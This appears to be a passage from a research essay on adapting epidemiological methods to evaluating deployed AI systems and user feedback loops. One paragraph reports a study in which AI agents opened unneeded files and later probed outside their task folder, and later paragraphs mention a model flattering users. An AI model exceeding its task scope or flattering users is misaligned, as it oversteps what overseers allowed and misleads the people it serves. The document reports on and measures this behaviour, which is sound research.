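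Changes that the model doesn't cause also affect how well the developer's updates work. Lee and Zrnic simulated people's responses to a credit-scoring model, using data on 30,000 borrowers. When the part of the data that the model didn't influence changed at random, retraining on the latest data worked less well the larger that part was. When that part stayed fixed, retraining worked better the larger it was, because less of the data reacted to each new model.

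### What others have borrowed from epidemiology

No study seems to have adapted a coupled model of behaviour and disease in this way and fitted it to data from a deployed AI system. The two closest preprints of 2026 rely mainly on simulation.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it first. They learn from experience, and they become more inclined to accept answers unchecked when they see colleagues do so. With a poor AI and hard tasks, raising this influence from zero to its highest setting cut checking from 29% of tasks to 0.2%, although the AI never changed. In a population like this, complaints would probably fall as well, since people who don't check answers miss the errors. Making checking easier raised the rate only from 4% to 12% at a middling level of influence, while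 making other people's checking highly visible restored it almost completely.

These results follow from assumed behaviour. To fit the model, Biswas would need records of how often people check, how this depends on what they see others do, and how their trust changes after checked and unchecked answers. The model also has no third equation, because the AI's quality is fixed.

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) concentrates on the loop that Biswas leaves out, in which AI models "infect" collections of text with their output and the contaminated text infects the models that developers train on it. The reproduction number is 2.62 in the baseline scenario, but ranges from 1.10 to 6.63 across three scenarios that Wang calls illustrative. The equations do not include users' behaviour.

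Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 use the term "AI epidemiology" or something close to it, but they mostly borrow methods from surveillance and cohort studies. Parikh and colleagues treat AI as an exposure that may affect people's health. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2025) proposes recording every exchange between an expert and an AI system in eight standard fields, including the AI's conclusion, its agreement with policy and evidence, and whether the expert overrode it. Tempest-Walters deliberately keeps these records out of retraining and describes the framework as analogous to epidemiology rather than a form of it. The overrides are still the kind of behavioural data a coupled model needs.

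Mengesha and colleagues estimate trends in harm and in use separately, then classify each risk. If use is growing while harm per use falls, they call the risk "mitigating". They argue that trends are more robust than absolute numbers when reporting biases are stable. But feedback can change those biases. In the complaints example, complaints per answer fell by 40% while the error rate stayed the same. If use was growing, an analyst who relied on complaints would wrongly classify the risk as mitigating.

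*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrects incident counts for reporting delays, use and media attention. Its 75 self-driving car incidents had an average reporting delay of 170 days. The paper compares these incidents with the collision reports that California requires from companies, and concludes that statistical models alone are inadequate and that experts should make the final judgement. For deepfakes, it measures attention by Google searches and treats it as an outside input. A coupled model would instead let incidents raise attention, which in turn raises reporting.

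In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) follow AI agents the way medical researchers follow people. They gave 200 agents, running on nine underlying models, the same 18 tasks. Agents that had opened files they didn't need had about twice the odds of later "probing", for instance by looking outside their task folder (odds ratio 1.96, interval 1.08 to 3.55). As agents completed more tasks, they opened fewer unneeded files but probed about as often. Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing agents from opening unneeded files would prevent a quarter of the probing if the link is causal, but both behaviours could have a common cause. The study's design is useful for measuring how an agent's behaviour changes over its working life. But the study has no human users and fixes the underlying model at the start, so it can't show how people and model updates affect each other.

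### Where the analogy fails

An SEIR model starts from the undisputed fact that people catch the disease from infectious people. No mechanism for trust in an AI assistant is as well established. Biswas uses a standard formula for choice, but another researcher could reasonably use a different one and get a different tipping point. As with risk scores, the company can rely less on theory if it logs what people do and randomises what they see, but it still needs a theory to forecast what would happen under conditions it has never tried.

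Users may also act strategically. People in an epidemic weigh benefits and drawbacks too, but they rarely gain from distorting the case count. Fybish and Susnjak describe a patient who exaggerates symptoms to get a high-risk score and the extra care that comes with it. Users of an assistant might likewise complain about good answers if each complaint earned a refund. Audits would reveal these complaints, and the company could vary the refund at random to measure its effect on them. The model can tolerate some unpredictable behaviour. Lin and Zrnic show that if 10% of people act arbitrarily and the model describes the rest correctly, its probability for any event is wrong by at most 10 percentage points.

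Developers change the system during the study, often in response to the data that the evaluator is studying. New variants also interrupt epidemic studies, but nobody releases them in response to the data. However, a company can keep an old version of its assistant running for a random 2% of its users, which an epidemiologist can't do with an old variant, and it can log the date of every change. Randomising helps only if the company measures the right outcome. For example, OpenAI tested its flattering model on real users before release, but the test measured how much they liked it.

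An assistant that personalises its outputs may give two users very different answers to the same question, whereas people infected with the same variant have caught much the same thing. The evaluator can group logged answers by type, and the company can switch personalisation off for a random group of users. OpenAI has seen the assistant's memory of past conversations worsen flattery in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. A trial that switched memory off for some users could test whether it does.

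Both remedies have drawbacks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an earlier decline in quality, in August and September 2025, when user reports were again hard to interpret at first. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not reported. Engineers can therefore see more of the conversations that led to complaints than of those that did not, so they can't easily estimate the reporting rate. A company could ask a random sample of users for permission to audit their conversations, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Outside evaluators usually have no access to logs and no power to randomise unless they recruit users themselves, like the researchers who used a browser extension to rearrange search results.
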